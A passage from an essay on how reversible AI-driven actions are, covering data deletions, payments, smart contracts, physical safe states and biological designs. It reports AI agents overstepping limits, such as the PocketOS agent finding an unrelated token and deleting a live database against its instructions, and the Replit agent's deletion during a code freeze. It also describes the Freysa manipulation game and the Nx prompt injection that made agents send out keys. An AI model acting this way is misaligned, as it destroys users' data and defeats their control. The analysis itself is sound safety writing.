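The objection is probably right for much ordinary knowledge. An AI that explains how a lock works adds little to the danger of burglary. Bostrom also gave a reason to be wary of secrecy, which is that clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to attract interest in it. *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An AI that refuses one question after answering nineteen others may likewise show an adversary which one matters.

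Bostrom thought that discussing an idea that is already public can do more harm, because the discussion may draw attention to it. An AI can also gather scattered facts, discard the wrong ones and explain the rest to a person who could not have followed the original sources. PHP's source code had been public for years, but that did not give everyone who could read it a working attack.

The PHP case doesn't settle how much the AI contributed. Calif's researchers were specialists, and no equally skilled team spent the same two weeks on the problem without AI. To answer the objection, researchers would need to measure added capability:

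added capability = chance of success with the AI − chance of success without it.

Both groups should be free to use search engines, books and anything else already available. The researchers should choose people with realistic skills, assign them to the groups at random and judge what they manage to do rather than how convincing their written plans sound. For dangerous subjects, participants would have to work on a harmless substitute task, as in laboratory trials of AI assistance with biology.

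Small trials can easily miss an important difference. Suppose 2 people in 1,000 would succeed without the AI and 6 in 1,000 with it. The AI triples the success rate, but a trial would need roughly 3,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the researchers test an easier stage of the work, where success rises from 20% to 30%, they need only about 290 people per group. They then have to argue that people who do better at that stage would also be more likely to complete the whole task.

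A large, well-run trial that found no difference would support the objection for the model and task tested, and for people with skills like the participants'. It would be weaker evidence about a stronger model released six months later, or about experts if the participants were beginners.

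## Code and commands that take effect when they run

Unlike a leaked text, which does harm only after somebody reads it and acts on it, a program takes effect when a computer runs it, often faster than anyone could follow. Database commands and self-executing financial contracts work this way.

Someone following an AI's advice has a chance to notice a mistake that a program would carry out immediately. Suppose a woman asks an AI how to clear old photos off her computer. If it advises her to delete everything taken before 2015, she opens the albums one at a time and stops when she sees that the second is her sister's wedding. If it instead writes a program that deletes those photos, and she runs it, the wedding pictures are gone within seconds, along with several thousand others.

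In a Reddit post from September 2026, which has since disappeared, a developer alleged that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 470 files a second.

The developer had told the agent to try its repairs on copies and leave the originals alone. But the test copy contained 614 junctions, ordinary-looking Windows folders that point to another location, as TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains. The clean-up followed them into the live files. A person who read the clean-up command beforehand might well have approved it, because its effect depended on where the junctions pointed.

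### From a proposed command to a backup

Refusing a command before it runs does little harm, and people can first read it or try it on a copy of the system. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and data, offers a feature that collects proposed changes and shows how they differ from the current set-up before any of them takes effect. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes the feature in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

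Next, someone or something has to permit the command. Often this is a person clicking "approve". Anthropic measured how well that works in a controlled experiment with 1,053 testers, described in @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. One approval prompt in each session was for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it, while an automatic check blocked it in 937 cases (89%). The share of testers who stopped the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the automatic check's rate stayed level. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the check still let 116 dangerous commands through.

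Permission also depends on credentials. A program usually identifies itself to a service with a token, a string of characters that works like a key. If the token doesn't cover deletion, the service rejects any request to delete, even if a person was persuaded to approve it.

Once the command is running, a person may be able to interrupt a job that takes an hour, but not one that takes a few seconds. The service can also build in a delay. After that, the effects spread. A wrong price in a shop's database affects nobody until the website displays it and customers start to order, so disconnecting the website early can contain the damage. The last safeguard is a backup, which can replace what the command destroyed if the copy survived and is recent enough to be useful.

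### PocketOS, April 2026

An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system that customers don't use. When it found that some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request.

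The request identified the volume, which held the live database, only by a code. Railway immediately deleted the volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. Crane said the whole process took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent why it had requested the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request, though this one fits the other facts. The agent was also under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

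The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but staff had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some firms that had signed up during those three months were still being billed but no longer had accounts. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

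Reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the past few months of data. Both accounts match Crane's first post, but on 27 April he announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the recovery "apparently" full, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data".

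SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* adds that Railway restored the data in about an hour from a separate set of disaster backups. This fits Crane's long wait if the hour covers only the restoration. So PocketOS probably got everything back within about three days, although only Railway is the source for the claim that nothing was missing. Crane's announcement, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, doesn't mention whether all the data was recovered.

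The deletion was therefore reversible, but only by Railway, and nobody at PocketOS knew this for most of that weekend. The recovery also could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

The agent wasn't strictly task-limited, since it chose to delete the volume and looked for a way to do it. But once it had the token, it needed only one request. If a task-limited AI had written that request and a tired employee had run it, Railway would have deleted the volume just as quickly.

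### A token for domains and a backup on the same disk

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS. He says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. He also says all of Railway's tokens have unlimited powers, which Abdelwahab disputes. Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, such as staging, but this token covered the entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

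A narrower token of the type Abdelwahab describes might not have helped. If the domains belonged to the live system, Crane would have needed a token for that system, and that token could presumably have deleted the live volume too. To prevent this, the token would have had to limit the operations allowed as well as the system it worked on, permitting changes to domains but not deletion of data. Crane asked for both kinds of limit.

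Railway also kept a volume's ordinary backups with the volume, and its documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Backups kept this way can help someone who has damaged a file, but not someone who has run a command that deletes the whole volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. Railway now delays deleting backups too.

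Suppose a company has a 1% chance of losing its database in a given year, and a 1% chance that its backup will be unusable when needed. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. If one command can delete both, that chance is at least as high as the chance that the command runs. PocketOS recovered its data because the agent's request didn't reach the offsite copies that Railway keeps in case of hardware failure or a disaster at a data centre.

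Other customers had already had the same problem. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for any copy of a volume from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, were immediate and permanent, while customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway's website, had 48 hours to undo it. The employee didn't mention an offsite copy. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any, so a deletion that looks permanent to a customer, or even to support staff, may be recoverable.

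### Other deletions, reported and alleged

The best-known earlier case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build programs by describing them. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to @IT, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times not to make changes.

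Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, according to a statement by its chief executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This protects the data better than another instruction would, because an agent that misreads its instructions still can't reach the live data. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported a separate case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

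In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had wiped the season. TV4 denied this. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first cited a "technical failure" and later that day said an investigation had blamed "the human factor" and not AI. The AI's role is only an allegation, but everyone agrees that the backup system failed and that the raw footage survived, so the editors can redo the edit. One source put the loss at several hundred days of work.

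A month later Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He had asked it to update some page numbers and gone to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service. The developer in the alleged September case had no copy elsewhere. His project's Git history was on the same computer, and the clean-up destroyed the stored contents but left the index, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't recover their contents.

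Somebody chose to publicise these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete the wrong thing. They do show how much the outcome depends on where the spare copy is. The professor and the developer made similar mistakes, but one of those mistakes caused little more than an afternoon's trouble.

### Ways to recover, and where they stop

A snapshot records the state of a disk or folder at one moment. It is quick to make and restore, but it lacks everything done since. With nightly snapshots, a company can lose up to a day's work, whereas PocketOS faced losing three months. A snapshot also covers only what its makers designed it to cover. Claude Code's built-in undo tracks changes made with its own editing tools, but not files that it deletes, moves or copies by running commands, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

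Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after the command to delete it. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to requests from programs so that an "overeager agent" can't erase data in a single exchange (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The data can now be recovered after such a request, but only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, the delay ends at six on Sunday evening, before the staff return on Monday. The customer's service can also stay down in the meantime. According to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another thread on Railway's forum, a volume awaiting deletion is frozen, so its owner can't browse the files or connect it to a program as usual.

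The delay also doesn't help when a command deletes a volume's contents but leaves the volume in place. A Railway customer called docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, reported that a command inside a database had destroyed a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. The customer asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received, but was told that Railway's safeguards applied to the deletion of a volume, and this volume was intact. As far as Railway's systems could detect, the database had carried out a valid instruction. The customer had saved a copy of the database's raw files and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's log of changes.

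A separate backup is the most dependable of these methods, provided that the credentials that can delete the original can't also delete the copy. The backup also has to work when it is needed. The Swedish production company learned too late that its backup system had failed. Regular test restorations would probably have exposed the fault while the edit still existed.

Databases offer another protection, the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If an AI is moving an employee from one department's list to another's and the program crashes halfway, the database cancels the first half, so the employee doesn't vanish from both lists. But a transaction normally covers one database, and once the database has committed it, nobody can cancel it in this way.

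For work that spans several systems, engineers can pair each step with a compensating step. If an assistant books a train and a hotel and then finds that the conference is full, it cancels the hotel and then the train. Database researchers call such a sequence a saga. SagaLLM and STRATUS, two research systems from 2025, apply versions of this idea to AI agents. The method works only if someone has found a suitable compensating step for each action, and the cancellation may fail or incur a fee. It also needs a signal that something has gone wrong. In the PocketOS case the deletion succeeded, so a system that reversed only failed steps would not have responded. A reversibility gate like the one Waghmare and Sufi proposed would ask for confirmation before the request was sent.

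Staged release limits how many people a faulty program can reach, because the publisher sends it to a small group first and waits before widening the group. For example, a company with an update for 100,000 computers might start with 1,000. If the update erases the data on one computer in 100, about ten people in the first group lose their files, the company stops the release, and nearly a thousand others are spared. If it erases the data on one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the first group reports no trouble, and about ten people lose data by the end of the full release. The company would also miss a fault that appears only after a month if it waited only a day. Staged release could not have helped PocketOS, because it had a single live database and so could not test the deletion on a small part of it first.

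### Messages already sent and programs already run

All these methods work on systems that the owner controls. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder to a US police website during test tasks, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 false, incomplete visa applications through the State Department's site. If Anthropic restored its own computers to the day before, the police would still have the tip. Anthropic can explain the error to them, which may prevent further harm, but an officer may already have spent a morning investigating it.

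Programs can spread in the same way. Programmers often publish packages, which are bundles of code that others can install with one command. Installing a package may run some of its code immediately. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a package published by one of its models had run on 15 outside systems. A publisher can withdraw a package to prevent new downloads from that source, but this does not remove installed copies.

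By then the code may also have taken effect. In an attack on Nx, a tool that developers use to manage large collections of code, malicious code instructed AI agents on developers' computers to search for access tokens and keys and send them out, @IT reports. Removing the code doesn't undo the theft. The owners have to replace the tokens and keys, as they would a leaked password, but first they have to find out that they installed the malicious code. The publisher may not know who they are and has no right to search their computers.

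## Payments, trades and physical actions

A company can replace a stolen access key, but if the thief has already used it to send a payment, a new key won't bring the money back. Payment systems have a point of settlement finality, after which nobody can withdraw a payment.

The point at which a payment becomes irreversible may be legal or technical. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), which cover institutions that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, define final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer at a legally defined moment. They also require a clear cut-off after which a participant can't revoke an unsettled instruction. A bank that sends a wrong instruction at noon might therefore lose the right to cancel it at one o'clock, even though the money doesn't move until four.

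Making payments final protects the recipient. Someone selling a house can hand over the keys the same afternoon if she knows the buyer can't take the payment back. She is equally protected if the buyer's AI mistakenly added a zero to the amount.

### Cards, wires and blockchains

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. In a chargeback, the customer's bank takes the payment back from the seller. According to Stripe's *Chargeback time limits in the UK*, the card networks' rules, rather than UK law, set the time limit, which is usually 120 days but can reach 540. For a flight or a sports match, the 120 days start when the customer was due to receive the service, according to MoneySavingExpert, a British consumer site. In the United States, a credit card customer has 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to dispute it, under a rule published by the CFPB, the consumer finance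 regulator.

A bank wire is much harder to reverse. American banks send urgent payments through Fedwire, which handles each one as it arrives. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Service* describes the credit to the receiving bank as final and irrevocable. The sender's bank can still ask for the money back, but the recipient may have already withdrawn it. The National Consumer Law Center's written testimony, *Fraud in Focus* (2025), objects that banks claim wires are exempt from the US law on electronic transfers, which leaves customers exposed to losses of thousands of dollars.

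Americans who send money abroad can cancel within 30 minutes of paying and must get a full refund within three business days, under the CFPB's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*. The right to cancel ends early if the recipient collects the money or it reaches the recipient's account. Most consumer wires from the United States to other countries count as remittances, according to the CFPB's *money transfer frequently asked questions*.

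Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep with no bank in charge. The FTC's *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, a guide from the US consumer protection agency, warns that people who pay with cryptocurrency can usually get their money back only if the recipient returns it. Banxa's *crypto chargebacks explained*, a vendor's guide, says a bitcoin transfer becomes irreversible after about an hour, when the network has added six blocks of transactions. Careful recipients wait that hour to be sure of the payment, but the sender has no right to cancel during it.

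| Payment | Who can reverse it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase in the UK | The customer's bank | Usually 120 days, sometimes up to 540 |
| Consumer remittance from the US | The provider, if the sender asks | 30 minutes, or until the recipient has the money if that is sooner |
| Fedwire transfer | Nobody without the recipient's cooperation | No fixed period |
| Bitcoin transfer | Nobody without the recipient's cooperation | No fixed period |

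Suppose an AI books a holiday flat from a fake listing. The mistake is the same whether it pays by card or in bitcoin, but with a card the customer probably has months to dispute the charge.

A reversal can also shift the loss to someone else. Banxa points out that a card payment for cryptocurrency can be reversed even though the delivery of the coins can't. If the buyer later disputes the charge, the seller loses both the money and the coins.

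Some cryptocurrency companies are reconsidering whether transactions should be final. In September 2025, the president of Circle, which issues a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar (a stablecoin), said the company was exploring reversible transactions for fraud and disputes, but he saw "an inherent tension" between immediate transfer and irrevocability, according to PYMNTS's *Circle Exploring Refunds in Cases of Fraud or Disputes*. Circle can already freeze tokens, but it seldom freezes stolen ones, according to Protos' *Circle rarely freezes stolen funds but wants reversible transactions*. Freezing stops a thief from spending the tokens but doesn't return them to the victim.

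### Contracts that run as written

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Once somebody triggers it, the network's computers run the code without anyone checking whether the result matches what the parties intended.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant ask an AI to write a smart contract for a deposit. The contract should return the money to the tenant if the flat is undamaged and pay the landlord otherwise, but the AI enters the landlord's address for both outcomes. A bank employee might question a payment to the landlord after an inspection found no damage, but the contract will make it automatically. Unless the code allows someone to change or pause it, the tenant has to hope that the landlord returns the money, or take him to court.

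In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund made of such code on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's code prevented the attacker from moving the ether elsewhere for about four weeks. During that time, most of the network agreed to install new software that moved it to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

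Another mistake on Ethereum was not reversed. In November 2017 a user took control of a shared piece of code that hundreds of digital wallets depended on and triggered its self-destruct function, which made more than 500,000 ether inaccessible. Nobody had stolen the ether, and the network could in principle have changed its software again to restore it, but a proposal to do so failed to win enough support.

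### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The trading system used ordinary software of its time and no modern AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the SEC, explains what happened.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

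In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace the old function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on the old function, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

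The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. Its systems sent staff 97 emails naming the old function, starting around 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

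Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool couldn't stop orders and didn't display the firm's limits. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old function was still on those servers too, so the same error began there.

The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million every second that morning. An automatic stop could have acted on the warning before a person had time to read it.

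Knight could sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it owed, but only at the prices then available. Its own trades had helped move those prices, by more than 10% in 37 stocks. The final loss was about seven cents for every dollar of unwanted positions. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Some investors on the other side of Knight's trades got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

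Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have caught the missed server. Someone with plenty of time could have done that single task before the program was used. After 9:30, the firm was trying to correct a program that made tens of thousands of trades a minute while the firm discussed what to do.

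### Freysa, November 2024

Freysa, an AI with a far narrower job, guarded a cryptocurrency fund in a public game. It could only approve or refuse a transfer, and its instructions were never to hand over the money. Players paid a fee for each message trying to change its decision, and most of each fee went into the fund.

One player outwitted the Freysa AI agent. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports 482 attempts by 195 players. The fund had reached $47,316.05 when the player succeeded, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, and the last message cost $449.22.

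If all the earlier attempts failed, Freysa gave the right answer 481 times out of 482, but its one wrong approval released the whole fund. Starlog, an unsigned technical account, describes a smart contract that paid out once Freysa approved, without human confirmation.

*AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the transfer as actual harm to property. That seems a little severe, since the players had paid to compete for the money. The incident is more useful as a test of restricting an AI to a narrow task, though it involved only one AI and one fund. Freysa had very little authority, which limited the damage to the money in the fund but did not make the transfer any easier to reverse.

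The contract could have limited the damage further by paying out at most $1,000 a day. The winning message would then have cost the fund $1,000, and the operators could have switched Freysa off before the next payment. This limit would have worked without making Freysa any harder to persuade, but it would have ruined the game.

### Spending limits for AI agents

Payment companies have begun to build such limits into systems for AI agents that shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised. If the customer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the customer signs for the exact goods and price. If she wants the agent to buy concert tickets while she sleeps, she signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a time limit, and the agent can buy only if they are met.

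The signature makes it hard for anyone to alter the order unnoticed and gives banks evidence in a later dispute. It doesn't show that the seller is honest or that the customer read what she signed. A confirmation step is less effective when people give it little attention, as Yan's participants did when they approved unrequested actions after a few seconds' thought.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the same month for purchases inside ChatGPT, also limits what the credential can do. After the buyer confirms, the agent passes on a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. PocketOS's token, by contrast, could delete a database even though it was created to manage web addresses.

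Limits matter more on a blockchain, where there are no chargebacks. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced wallets for AI agents that let owners cap both single payments and total spending in a session. An owner needs both caps, because an agent stuck in a loop with only a $50 limit per payment could make a hundred $50 payments and lose $5,000. Adding a $200 session cap would stop it after four.

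A payment cap limits how much a customer can lose before someone has to check, and she can set it at an amount she could afford to lose, though it doesn't make any payment reversible. A machine that can injure people has no comparable setting.

### Injury and safe states

Serious physical harm is irreversible in a way that most financial loss isn't, even if an insurer pays every claim in full. If a bank pays back a stolen $500, the customer is almost exactly where she started. A court can award money to a man who has lost an eye, but the money won't restore his sight in that eye, and when someone dies, the compensation goes to other people.

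Engineers try to prevent such harm by giving machines a safe state, which a machine can enter when something is wrong or uncertain and stay in without causing further harm. A factory saw can stop its blade, and a lift can brake and stay in place. The safe state gives people time to find out what happened. Entering it is like refusing to give a doubtful output, except that the machine may already be moving.

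A driverless car can reach a safe state by parking. Standards for automated driving call this a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Stopping from 100 kilometres an hour takes about four seconds of hard braking on a dry road, and reaching the safe state also requires the car's software to be roughly right about the situation.

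In San Francisco in October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. If it had stayed there, rescuers could have reached her. Instead, its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over, a manoeuvre normally used to get out of traffic to a safe place. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise published in January 2024. She survived with serious injuries, and the dragging caused some of the harm.

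A stop that is safe for a car's passengers can also delay an ambulance behind it, and many cars stopping at once can hold up traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff to confirm they could go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff were slow to answer and traffic backed up.

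Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 56.7 million driverless miles than estimated for people driving in the same cities. The researchers all worked for Waymo, and the study doesn't show how much of the difference is due to having a safe state. Still, it suggests that a machine whose mistakes can kill may prevent more deaths than it causes.

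### Stopping in the middle of an operation

Before the first cut, a surgical robot can stop safely by withdrawing its instruments. If it stops after opening an artery, the patient keeps bleeding, and a surgeon may have only minutes to take over.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested a robot on part of a gallbladder removal. One AI model chose the next step and wrote it as an instruction, such as to grasp the tissue again, and a second model turned the instruction into movements. The robot had to clip the duct and the artery and then cut both, in 17 steps. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders without help from a person and corrected some of its own errors.

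The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so the test didn't involve bleeding, breathing or movement. Eight successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of around 30%.

Ordering the steps well can create points where a surgical robot can stop safely, even in an operation that has no single safe state. For example, surgeons clip a vessel on both sides of the planned cut before they cut it, so that the clips hold it closed afterwards. If a robot follows this order and stops after placing the clips or just after the cut, a surgeon can take over without facing a bleeding vessel. The order doesn't help if the robot clips and cuts the wrong duct, which is a known and serious error in human surgery too.

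### Time to review a military strike

A soldier can't call back a bullet after firing it. Operators can divert or destroy some missiles in flight if they notice the mistake in the seconds or minutes available. For most weapons, all useful review has to happen before anyone fires.

Sometimes people have very little time to decide whether to act on a system's output. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The automated system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Waiting wasn't safe, because a real missile might have killed them.

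Armies now also use AI to suggest targets for planned strikes, where the enemy has less direct control over the deadline. The best-known allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and a check of a sample had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

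At that speed an officer could go through 180 names in an hour, and 18 of them would be mistakes if the 10% figure held. Confirming that the target is male would catch a woman marked in error, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military rejected this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both sides agree that a person made the final decision, but they disagree about what that person did. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long the analysts took and how often they refused a target.

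The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't set a minimum time for that judgment. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines battlefield data and helps find targets. In exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

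Supporters argue that such systems could improve review. If software gathers in a minute the information that used to take an analyst a day, she can spend the rest of the day looking for signs that the target is a family home. Critics expect commanders to use the saved time to approve more targets, much as the software company studied by He and colleagues produced more code than its reviewers could read. The same software could lead to either outcome. If a team with eight hours a day for review goes from ten targets to 200, the average time per target falls from 48 minutes to less than two and a half.

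## Biological and chemical designs

Getting a new molecule or microbe from a computer file into the world usually takes weeks or months and requires several people to act. That leaves far more time to stop it than there is to stop a missile, but a microbe, unlike a missile, can reproduce once it is released.

### From a file to a beach

Suppose a company wants bacteria that break down spilled oil and asks an AI to redesign one of the bacteria's genes. The AI's output is a text file. People then have to make the DNA it describes, put the DNA into bacteria, and take the bacteria to a beach.

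| Stage | What exists | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A file | Delete it, if nobody has copied it |
| Review | The same file | Reject the design |
| Ordering | A request to a DNA supplier | Refuse to fill the order |
| Construction | A sample in a laboratory | Destroy the sample |
| Testing | Bacteria in sealed tanks | Destroy the bacteria, if none have escaped |
| Use or release | Bacteria on a beach | Perhaps not at all |

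A harmful design has to go through similar stages. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step on what would be a long pathway" to an attack. She sees technical, operational and motivational barriers all along it. She also says it is hard to test how much an AI would help from start to finish, so researchers have to rely on tests of single stages.

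At the last stage, it matters a great deal whether the product can multiply. A spilled litre of poison will not increase, and it may break down or a crew may clean it up, though neither will heal anyone it has injured. But a single bacterium that divides once an hour would have more than 16 million descendants after a day if its food lasted.

Even some living weapons don't spread from victim to victim. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States infected 22 people and killed five, and decontaminating the postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the infections stopped once people were no longer exposed to the spores.

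In June 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits on his walled estate with myxomatosis, a deadly rabbit disease, to get rid of the other rabbits there. The disease escaped, killed about 90% of France's wild rabbits within a few years and reached Britain and much of the rest of Europe. By the time anyone outside the estate knew, destroying the two original rabbits would not have stopped it.

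### What a computer check can tell about a new design

The best-known warning about AI and chemical design is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). It describes how a drug company set its model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, the model listed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

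Nobody made or tested any of the molecules for the study. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect such a model, not that the new molecules were toxic. If only a tenth of the predictions were right, the list would still contain 4,000 dangerous molecules, but that share is a guess. One bounded job produced the list, which could be an information hazard even if nobody ever made the molecules on it.

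A program that predicts toxicity learns from tested molecules, so it is most reliable for molecules that closely resemble them. A new molecule's effects in the body also depend on how much of it reaches each organ, what the liver turns it into and which of thousands of proteins it binds to. Much of this is unknown until someone measures it.

Whole genomes are even harder to design. Drug Target Review's coverage of the first viruses with AI-written genomes explains that genes and the sequences that regulate them interact in complex ways. A design can contain all the right genes and still fail because two of them don't work together.

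King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) describe that project in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, which first appeared as a preprint in September 2025. The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA, to write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They gave the models a well-studied bacteriophage as a template. They chose bacteriophages partly because these viruses don't infect people, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data.

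King and colleagues chose 302 designs that had passed their computer checks and built 285 of them. Sixteen produced working viruses, which differed in how well they grew. The other 269, about 94% of those built, didn't work despite having passed the checks.

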